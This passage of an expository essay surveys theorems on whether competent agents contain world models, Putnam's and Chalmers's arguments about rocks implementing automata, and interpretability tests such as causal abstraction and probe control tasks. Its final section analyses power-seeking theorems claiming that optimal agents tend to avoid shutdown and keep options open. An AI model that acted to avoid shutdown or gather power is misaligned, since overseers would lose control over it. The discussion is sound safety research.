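Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The probability that the door opens ten times in a row is 2.8 percent, compared with 9 percent for two failures in a row and 2.7 percent for three. A perfect robot therefore prefers to bet on two failures rather than ten openings, but switches to ten openings when the alternative is three failures. The algorithm takes the midpoint, 2.5 failures, and solves *p*¹⁰ = (1 − *p*)^2.5, which gives an estimate of 0.72 for *p*, the probability that the door opens.

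The test environment had 20 states, five actions and randomly generated transition probabilities. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in it, with ten agents for each number of steps. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
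| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped experienced agents most. In 500 steps an agent tries each action in each state only about five times, so its own estimates are rough, and asking it about deeper goals can't improve them.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was δ = 1, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. The recovered models were still fairly accurate. But each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover, from the agent's choices alone, a model that the researchers had built in, but not that an agent built without a model would contain one.

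### Rocks, coin tosses and lookup tables

A rock and a thermostat don't receive goals, so at best they make the same first move for every *k*. If that move is left, it amounts to a bet at *k* = 1 that the door will open at most once in ten pushes, which has a probability of about 0.01 percent. If the move is right, it amounts to a bet at *k* = 10 that the door will open more than ten times in ten pushes, which is impossible. Even if something else does the pushing for them, their failure rate is nearly 1 in the first case and exactly 1 in the second, so the theorem gives no useful limit for either object.

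Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that moving at random is an optimal way to complete these goals after the first step, because there is no time limit. In an environment with two actions, a random policy therefore wins half its bets and has a failure rate of at most 0.5 on them, although its choices carry no information about the door. The original theorem excludes this policy by requiring a deterministic agent. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomize, but has to require a failure rate below 0.5.

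A lookup table can satisfy both the hypotheses and the conclusion. Suppose its entries for the ten goals are "right" for *k* = 1 to 6 and "left" for *k* = 7 to 10. Although the number 0.7 appears nowhere in the table, an observer can estimate the door's probability from these entries just as well as from the choices of a robot that calculates the odds.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in the table with left or right for the ten goals. Ignoring ties, a perfect agent could produce only ten of these tables, whatever the door's probability, because it never goes back to "right" after switching to "left". If the probability is 0.7, only one table is optimal. Someone who filled in the table by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting it right, and the theorem would still apply to a table that was right by luck. The proof therefore doesn't support the paper's stronger wording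 that such an agent "must have learned" the model, though luck is a very unlikely explanation when there are thousands of transitions to get right.

It is fair to object that, for the ten goals at the door, the conclusion only restates the hypothesis. The goals in the proof are bets about *p*, so it is unsurprising that winning them requires choices that depend on *p*. The theorem is more interesting for agents with broad competence, because it applies even if they were never trained on such bets. If an agent can achieve any compound goal, it can achieve these too.

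Renaming the states doesn't affect the result if the goals use the new names too. If only the goals use them, the robot goes to the wrong places and no longer meets the competence condition. This constraint is an advantage over interpretations that an observer makes up after watching a system. Merging states can affect the result, however. If "locked" and "unlocked" both count as "closed", the chance that a push works may depend on what happened earlier, which the theorem doesn't allow.

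### A model in the choices and a model in use

Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean that the agent's policy determines the model. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models* (2025), and "need" suggests that the agent uses the model, which the theorem doesn't establish.

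They also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Model-free training teaches an agent which actions lead to high reward without having it estimate transition probabilities. The theorem shows that if this training produces a competent agent, the agent's choices will determine a model anyway. It doesn't show that the training fails.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, looked for world models in agents with model-free training. For each goal, the agents learn the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward they can expect after taking that action, with later rewards discounted. Suppose that under some goal an open door is worth 10 and a closed door 2, and the agent values a push at 7.6. If its values are consistent, then 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 7.6, where *p* is the probability that the push opens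 the door, so *p* = 0.7. Each goal gives one such equation. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with random outcomes, having as many goals as states is enough to determine all the probabilities, for almost every choice of rewards.

In one experiment, researchers trained agents to control a simulated arm with two joints, using four goals that involved only the fingertip's position. They extracted a model of the arm's movements from the agents' values, then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were nearly optimal at making the joints reach a given speed, which none of the original goals had involved. The original agents chose actions according to their learned values, without using a model to plan. So the values held enough information for a new kind of goal, even though the agents weren't using it for that.

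Some of this information may have come from the extraction method. The guarantees that Letcher and colleagues prove for an arm like this require more than four goals, so the program that fits the model may have filled gaps with built-in assumptions, such as a preference for smooth functions. In another experiment, they trained one agent to drive a simulated car to given positions and another to reach given speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. The researchers suggest that agents with very different goals can encode similar models, but an error shared by both models could also come from the extraction method. Richens and colleagues raise a similar doubt about methods for finding models inside neural networks, because it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the tool.

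Another question is where in an agent the model would be. In the door example, no single choice reveals the probability, so the observer has to compare the robot's responses to several goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that earlier theorems all similarly derive the model from an agent's responses to different known tasks. It studies agents that receive no label for their task and observe only their own experience, so any information they have about the environment has to be in their memory.

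### Competence at fewer goals

The theorem allows any failure rate below 1, but the agent must stay within that rate on every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that this requirement is unrealistic. They prove that an agent that isn't optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Such agents therefore can't keep to one failure rate as goals get deeper, and the recovered model needs deep goals to be accurate. This result is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the depth in advance and lets agents use their whole history.

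Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time, since a robot might know its way to a key and a door but have false expectations about the rest of a building. Their algorithm has the agent choose between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes. If each of ten pushes opens the door with probability 0.7, a perfect robot first prefers the lower number at *r* = 7, and the estimate is 7.5/11, or about 0.68. This is closer to 0.7 than 0.65 is, but the bets are easier to get wrong. Exactly eight openings are 87.5 percent as likely as exactly seven, so a robot with a failure rate of only 0.125 could choose eight.

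Their algorithm certifies a transition if the agent's bets are compatible with the true probability, so running it requires already knowing that probability or having a good estimate of it. In a simulated maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions. It often went in circles when given a task with a pen and paper at uncertified transitions.

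Without some competence requirement, the observer can't trust the recovered model. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior counts as good. This resembles choosing a utility function after seeing what an agent does. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires less competence and proves a weaker result, that agents competent at a limited set of intended outcomes encode a partial model covering the actions relevant to those outcomes.

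*What Capable Agents Must Know* requires competence only on average over the bets in the proof, and allows the agent to randomize. The average error of the recovered probabilities is then at most roughly a constant divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, plus a term proportional to the average failure rate. The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, because an agent with a good average can still be completely wrong about a few transitions. This version suits the agents in the original experiments better, since all of them failed completely at some goals.

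### Agents that can't see everything

Full observation of the state matters less than competence. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomizing agents still holds if the agent sees only partial or unreliable signs of its state, and even if every state looks the same. This is possible because, after the first step, a robot can complete the goals by moving at random, without noticing that it has pushed a door. It only has to place the right bet at the start, which requires its choice to depend on the door's probability.

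The goals in this proof still refer to the real states. If they refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. If everything looks the same to a robot, it can achieve any achievable goal about its observations without its choices depending on the door's probability. The theorem therefore has content because it assumes competence at goals whose success depends on the transition probabilities. Full observation is one way to ensure that goals about what the agent sees are also goals about the real states.

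*What Capable Agents Must Know* examines what can be inferred from an agent's choices when its goals concern only future observations. A simple bet on whether an event will happen isn't enough to determine the event's probability, because a perfect agent bets on the event whether its probability is 60 or 90 percent. The paper constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same best choice for every such bet.

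The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the event is that the robot sees the door open after one push, and the lotteries have winning chances of 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95. A perfect robot prefers betting on the door to entering any of the seven lotteries below 70 percent, but prefers the other three lotteries to the bet, so the estimate is 7/10.

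Agents that see only part of their environment also need memory, for much the same reason as Wentworth's regulator did. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves a version of this for agents that aren't optimal. If two histories end with the same observation but favor opposite bets by a clear margin, an agent with a low enough average failure rate can't merge them in its memory. For example, a robot may need to remember whether it locked a door that looks the same either way.

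## The claim that a rock runs every program, and its counterpart for neural networks

Cognitive scientists often explain what people do by the programs their brains run. On this view, a program can run on any material whose states change in the right pattern, whether silicon chips, brass wheels or nerve cells. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that this makes such explanations empty. He offered a proof that every ordinary physical object, including a rock, runs every program of a simple kind. If he is right, saying that a person's brain runs one of these programs doesn't rule anything out, because every ordinary object runs it too.

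### A rock from 12:00 to 12:07

Putnam's programs are finite-state automata, which have a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. The simplest kind receives no input, so the rule alone determines what it does. An interpretation map is here a function from a system's physical states to the automaton's states. The system runs the automaton if, under some such map, its physical changes follow the rule.

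Putnam considers an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock that sits still for seven minutes. He argues that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because gravity and radiation from outside keep changing it slightly. Let *s*₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. No two of these sets overlap. Putnam then defines *a* as being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and *b* as being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.

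| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's state | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| Grouped state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the rule requires. Each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences of seven As and Bs has exactly one grouping of the rock's states that produces it. The claim that the rock follows a given sequence under some grouping therefore rules out none of the 128.

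The philosopher David Chalmers rejects Putnam's conclusion without relying on the obvious objection that these groupings are arbitrary, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that widely accepted physical states also group together unconnected arrangements. For example, two objects can have the same electric charge even though their particles are in different places.

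### Transitions that never happen

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. The automaton's rule specifies what would happen from any of its states, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside all seven sets, so being in *a* doesn't reliably lead to *b*. The automaton may also have a third state, C, that leads to A. Nothing about the rock corresponds to this part of the rule, because the rock was never in a state labeled C.

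Chalmers therefore requires every transition in the rule to hold counterfactually. For example, if the system were in a state labeled C, it would have to move to one labeled A. He then shows that this requirement is easy to meet. The system needs a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. A wristwatch strapped to the rock could be the clock, and a movable pebble on top could be the dial.

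| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

In both rows, each state leads to the one the rule prescribes. This is true of the second row even if the dial stays at 1 all day, because the system would have gone from C to A if the dial had been at 2. The same method works for any automaton without input, if the dial is given extra settings for any states still missing. The method also needs a clock that doesn't run out of new states, which Chalmers considers realistic. So every system with a clock and a dial runs every automaton without input, and most physical systems contain both.

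Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed path from its starting state until it begins to repeat itself, as a wind-up toy does.

### Inputs and a record of them

When an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on both its current state and the input. Consider a turnstile that a coin unlocks and a push locks again. It must be locked after a coin and then a push, but unlocked after a push and then a coin. The rock's clock shows the same time in both cases, so a single physical state would need both labels. No map can assign two labels to one state, so the rock with its clock and dial doesn't run the turnstile's program.

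This works only if the theorist can't also relabel the inputs afterwards. Sprevak points out that if any physical event at the rock's surface can count as a coin, Putnam's grouping method applies to the surface too. The theorist therefore has to say in advance which physical events are inputs, such as keystrokes for a word processor.

But suppose the rock also has a device that records every coin and push in order, which Chalmers calls an input memory. "Coin, push" and "push, coin" then leave the system in different physical states, so a map can label the first "locked" and the second "unlocked". It can label every other record with the state the turnstile would be in after those inputs. Chalmers shows that any system with an input memory and a dial runs every automaton that has the same input-output behavior as the system.

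He gives the example of two machines that print zero whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime. With an input memory and a dial attached, the first machine counts as running the second machine's program, although no part of it checks whether any number is prime.

On this account, the claim that a system runs a given program rules out systems with the wrong behavior but barely constrains how a system produces its behavior. A giant lookup table might run the same automaton as a person, because the current position in the table records all the inputs so far. Chalmers isn't certain of this, since any real table ends and the right transitions stop there, though he notes that human lives end too.

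### Programs with several parts

Chalmers's remedy is to describe programs as combinatorial state automata, his term for automata whose states have several components. A rule gives each component's next value, which may depend on the current values of all the components and on the input. A physical system runs such an automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the transitions hold for every combination of values.

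A simple example is a program with two cells, each containing 0 or 1, that swap values at every step. Suppose someone tries to run it on a rock whose left and right halves each have a clock and a dial. When the left cell contains 0, its next value must be 0 if the right cell contains 0, and 1 if the right cell contains 1. But the right half of the rock doesn't affect the left half, so the left half enters the same physical state in both cases, and that state would again need two labels.

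A theorist could avoid this by having every part keep a complete record of all the parts. Chalmers calculates that with three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original length. The system would soon be larger than the known universe. He concludes that a physically possible system can run a complex automaton of this kind only if its parts affect one another in the way the program describes.

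Under this definition, a thermostat runs a simple two-state program, but neither a thermostat nor a rock runs a chess program. A lookup table also fails if its current position is the only part that changes. A device that tosses coins fails because its transitions aren't reliable. Everything runs the one-state automaton, but this isn't a problem for the definition.

Chalmers admits that his definition is still too broad, because the ever-growing systems would satisfy it if they could exist. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open what would count as uniform.

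### Two objections to Chalmers's conditions

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, denies that unused transitions can make the difference between a system with experiences and one without. Suppose a robot looks at a red square for its whole working life and, because of the program it runs, has an experience of red. Since its input never changes, the program follows a single path, and an engineer could delete the unused branches one by one without changing anything the robot does. At the end, the robot follows a fixed sequence of states, which a simple counter could reproduce under one of Putnam's maps. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting a branch the robot never uses would end the experience. He concludes that if the original robot has experiences because of its program, so do the counter and a rock.

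Chalmers replied that the first robot is sensitive to its input and the last one isn't. Bishop answered that a broken camera connection could also remove this sensitivity. If the robot's image memory always contains a red square, the robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program runs exactly as before.

Bishop's argument challenges the view that running the right program is enough for having experiences. It leaves Chalmers's account of programs largely intact. Bishop claims only that a rock reproduces one run of the program, which Chalmers had already granted. Each deletion does change which program the robot runs, as an engineer could show by replacing the red square with a green one.

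Sprevak objects more directly that Chalmers's definition still doesn't rule out the claim that a rock runs every program. An automaton with several components is easy to rewrite as one with a single component. For example, the values 3 and 2 can become the single number 2³ × 3² = 72, which can be factored to recover both. The two descriptions have the same states and transitions, so nearly all the content of Chalmers's definition comes from the requirement that each component have its own region.

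Sprevak thinks this requirement is too strict for some real computers, because a computer can store several values in the same place by using different frequencies, and it can move a value around its memory while a program runs. He also thinks the requirement is too weak. He divides an object into neighboring regions, applies Putnam's method to each, and treats whatever happens at the borders as signals between them. He says it isn't hard to make the resulting transitions hold counterfactually, but he doesn't show how. The two-cell example suggests that it is hard, since each region would have to respond differently to every state of its neighbors.

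Sprevak makes a stronger point when he asks what makes two parts independent. An answer should be clear, should not let a rock count as running every program, and should not depend on anyone's interests or judgments. Sprevak finds that any two of these aims are fairly easy to achieve together, but that nobody has achieved all three. He prefers an answer that appeals to what the parts represent.

### Maps that contain the answer

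In Putnam's construction, the theorist writes down the automaton's sequence of states, ABABABA, and then uses it to map the rock's states to the automaton's. The rock only supplies seven distinct states to label. Suppose the automaton searches for prime numbers. To label the rock's state at noon tomorrow, someone has to work out what the automaton will be doing by then, so nobody can learn about primes by watching the rock. Shah's utility function was useless for prediction for the same reason.

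A pocket calculator also needs an interpretation map, since its display is only a pattern of dark segments. But the manufacturer fixed this map before anyone entered a sum, and it gives the right answers to sums that nobody has tried before. This suggests two ways to give content to the claim that a system runs a program: to limit how complicated the map may be, and to fix the map using some cases and then test it on others. The same precautions apply to the beliefs that an observer attributes to a regulator, which also depend on a map.

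### Matching a neural network to an algorithm

Artificial neural networks pass numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Interpretability researchers study how these networks work, and can record and change any of these numbers. They often want to know which algorithm a trained network has learned. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat this question as a version of Putnam's problem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). In their account, a network runs an algorithm if its numbers can be suitably translated into new variables, so that changing those variables has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. Whether a network runs a given algorithm therefore depends on which translations are allowed.

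In one of their examples, a network is given four symbols and must output yes if the first pair and the second pair both match or both differ, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, researchers run it on a circle, a circle, a star and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct answer is no. They then take the numbers inside the network that supposedly record the result for the first pair, and replace them with the corresponding numbers from a run in which the first pair didn't match. The same swap in the algorithm would change the answer to yes, because both pairs would now count as different. The network passes if its answer also changes to yes. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that it passes.

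The test meets one of Chalmers's demands because it covers what would have happened under other conditions. Networks usually spread a piece of information over many neurons, so the researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's numbers into new variables. They then swap the values of these variables instead of the values of individual neurons. They train the map to make the test succeed.

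Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test excludes almost nothing if the map can be any reversible function. For any network and any algorithm that satisfy their five assumptions, some such map passes every swap.

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different numbers in every layer.
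- Every layer can take on numbers that lead to any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption gives every layer an input memory in Chalmers's sense. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input from the layer's numbers and work out the value of any variable in the algorithm. The third assumption ensures that, for every swap, some numbers produce the answer the algorithm would give, and the map can send the swapped variables to those numbers. Under the last assumption, the network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes, so the result only matches networks to algorithms that behave the same way. As in Chalmers's argument about input memories, a system counts as running every program that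 behaves as it does.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The task was to continue sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver was named first or second. With a complicated alignment map, randomly initialized models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. Because these models were untrained, the method for picking the right name must have come from the map.

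The simpler linear maps, whose outputs are weighted sums of the layer's numbers, came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model with 410 million parameters. During training, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own success at the task, which began to improve only after about 3,000 steps. The most complicated map was almost perfect at every stage. In the task with four symbols, linear maps worked much worse in the last layer of a small network than in earlier layers. This difference disappeared with complicated maps, so those maps alone would have given no information about where the network keeps the result for each pair.

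Testing on new cases also helped. The map's accuracy was low on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences, apparently because it had memorized facts about particular names. But it had passed ordinary tests on new sentences with familiar names, so how much a test on new cases rules out depends on how much those cases differ from the training cases.

### Random labels as a baseline

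Interpretability researchers had met the same difficulty earlier with probes. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers inside a network. If it succeeds, the network may have represented parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes control tasks to tell these apart. In the control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of the same 45 labels used in the real task, so that "dog" might always be a 17 and "run" always a 3. Since these assignments have nothing to do with language, a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

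They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well. But the large one also learns almost any other labels, so its success on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Economists make the same comparison when they check how well a theory of choice fits random data.

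Selectivity can also change conclusions about the network. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes words easier to tell apart, not because it represents parts of speech better.

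Control tasks have weaknesses as a baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task almost perfectly, by returning the label that each word had in training. The task therefore measures memorization of words and may reveal little about how easily a probe could learn a more language-like task by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends partly on the network, so subtracting it doesn't isolate what the probe contributes. Control tasks remain a standard check, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents them as a baseline for probes.

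### Four conditions for a world model

Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg build on this work in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, where they ask when a network's internal numbers contain a model of the world. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and controls the motors. The supposed model is the robot's position on a floor plan. They set four conditions for such a model, each of which rules out a trivial case.

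| Condition | Trivial case that it removes |
|---|---|
| Simple functions, of kinds chosen in advance, lead to the model both from the world and from the network's numbers | Any function of the network's numbers counts as a model of something |
| No equally simple function leads from the input to the model | The camera already supplies the robot's coordinates |
| No equally simple function leads from the output to the model | The network's task is to report the robot's position |
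| The model helps to determine some aspect of the output | The network stores the position but never uses it |

The first condition deals with interpretation maps like Putnam's. Without it, a researcher could apply any function to the network's numbers, call the result a model, and define what it models by tracing it back to the world.

Li and colleagues call a model that meets the second condition "learned", and they show that it is easy to overlook how much the input already contains. Some networks represent words as lists of numbers in which one direction corresponds to gender and another leads from countries to their capitals, but simple counts of which words occur near each other contain roughly the same directions. Another example is a swinging pendulum, whose state has two variables, position and speed. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of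 a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a system with *n* variables, so five readings of the pendulum's angle will usually do. A network that receives such readings and represents the pendulum's full state may therefore only be passing on its input.

A model that meets the third condition is "emergent". For example, researchers found a single neuron that tracked the writer's mood in a network whose task was only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. This is more interesting than finding mood represented in a network whose task is to report whether a review is positive, which would be unsurprising.

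This neuron also met the fourth condition, which the clock taped to the doorstop would fail. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write positive reviews, and fixing it at another produced negative ones.

These conditions concern what happens inside a network, unlike the theorem that recovers a world model from an agent's behavior, which also covers lookup tables. Li and colleagues don't want to say that a lookup table has a model of tic-tac-toe just because it lists the correct board for every sequence of moves.

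### Deciding which maps are simple

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can mislead even when it passes tests on interventions and so might seem to satisfy both the first and the last condition. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language model has an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. A direction elsewhere in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

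Suppose the added neuron is at −3 for "the man" and +3 for "the woman", while the verb direction is at −1 for both, and any value above 0 makes the verb plural. An alignment map can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable. If researchers replace the man's value of this variable with the woman's, both coordinates rise by 3. The added neuron goes from −3 to 0, which has no effect, but the verb direction goes from −1 to 2, and the model outputs "are" instead of "is". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb's number, although it doesn't. Using linear maps, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found spurious features of this kind in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary for a faithful interpretation but not sufficient. They would also require that the map not join two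 directions that work independently in the model, though they acknowledge that "independently" is hard to define, just as it was for the parts of Chalmers's automata.

Relabeling can make even tiny circuits with different components look equivalent. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the four-symbol task that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four symbols. It has no component for the second pair. But the first result and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible translation turns this circuit into the one that checks each pair and then compares the results. Under that translation, the two circuits respond in the same way to corresponding interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that such agreement doesn't establish where in a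 system each variable is.

Restricting the maps too much can also make a researcher miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode a symbol's position in the length of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction. A linear map can't separate the two, so a researcher who allows only linear maps would miss a variable that the network uses. Researchers still have a reason to prefer linear maps that isn't just taste. Each layer of a network typically starts by taking weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so it can easily use whatever a linear map can find in them. But this is a rule of thumb for neural networks, and it doesn't help in choosing maps for a rock or a brain.

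Li and colleagues suggest that the map from the world to the model be a function that people can readily understand, though they concede that this class is vague. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and advise researchers to decide case by case. A researcher who tries a linear map, then a more complicated one, and stops when the test succeeds has chosen the map because it passed. Anyone who claims that a network runs a particular algorithm has to say which maps count as simple before training one, and defend that choice on grounds other than its success.

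## The claim that most goals favor keeping options open

Many AI safety researchers expect that an AI system with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with most goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics reply that it projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the intuitions on both sides with proofs. Shah's construction shows that every policy fits some utility function, so they asked which actions are best under most utility functions. They counted utility functions by relabeling the outcomes, so their proof depends on a method usually used to show that a claim is empty.

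### Six ways to value three rooms

Suppose a robot stands at a junction in a house. If it goes left, it enters the cellar and stays there permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a landing, where it can choose to settle in the kitchen or the study. Its utility depends only on where it settles, and the three rooms have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Cellar | Kitchen | Study | Best first step |
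|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best for four of the six utility functions. The six form an orbit, which is the set of all functions made by permuting the values among the outcomes.

The proof works by swapping values. If left is best, the cellar has the highest value. Swapping the cellar's value with the kitchen's makes right best, and so does swapping it with the study's. Each function that favors left therefore yields two that favor right, and no two swaps produce the same function. With *n* rooms on the right, each function that favors left yields *n* that favor right.

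The theorem rules out any orbit in which more functions favor left than right. This holds for any three values, even if some are equal. But the theorem doesn't rule out any particular robot going left, as two rows of the table show. To conclude that a robot will probably go right, one has to assume how likely each function is. If all six are equally likely, the probability is two thirds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" counts every function in an orbit equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others.

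### Shutdown as a room with no exit

The general theorems cover environments with finitely many states, where the agent's reward depends on its current state. Suppose that the futures available after going right include a relabeled copy of those available after going left, and that the agent can reach the states on each side only by first going that way. Then, in every orbit, going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left. Few environments have such exact symmetry. The condition is easier to meet for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, because only the states they keep visiting affect that average.

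Designers often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, like the cellar. If an agent can settle in other states instead, at least as many reward functions favor settling elsewhere as favor shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one final screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions over these screens therefore favor escaping, even though few resemble the game's usual score.

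The paper also defines a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward obtainable from *s*, and γ discounts later rewards. If each room's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the cellar's power is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the landing's is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards, and if all the reward were in the cellar, the cellar would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore also consider every distribution produced by relabeling the rooms, and prove that the landing has more power than the cellar in at least half of them.

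An agent can gain power in this sense without making anyone else worse off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. They also describe an environment where heading for the state with more power is a detour under most reward functions.

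### Rooms and button presses

The count varies with what the utility function can depend on. Suppose that after its first step the robot presses a button ten times, choosing between the same two buttons each time. Upstairs, one button takes it to the kitchen and the other to the study, but in the cellar the buttons do nothing. The table covers the case where no two outcomes have the same utility.

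| Utility depends on | Outcomes after left | Outcomes after right | Share of relabelings that favor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final room | 1 | 2 | 66.7% |
| The sequence of rooms | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| The rooms and the buttons pressed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

When only the sequence of rooms matters, a robot in the cellar has one possible history, while a robot upstairs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. When the button presses matter too, the cellar also has 1,024 histories, one for each sequence of presses. Each history on the left can then be paired with the history on the right that has the same presses. Swapping the values within each pair turns any function that favors left into one that favors right, and vice versa, so the two kinds are equally common and the tendency disappears.

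Alexander Turner, the lead researcher on the theorems, applied this to coherent preferences, meaning those that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Each coherent set of preferences corresponds to a utility function, and relabeling the outcomes changes both in the same way, so the counts carry over. If we know only that a robot has coherent preferences over complete histories of actions and observations, we have no evidence about which way it will go. If we know that it has coherent preferences over final rooms, we have some evidence that it will go right, provided that we treat the relabelings as about equally likely. That evidence also depends on the floor plan, and we would have none in a house with one room on each side.

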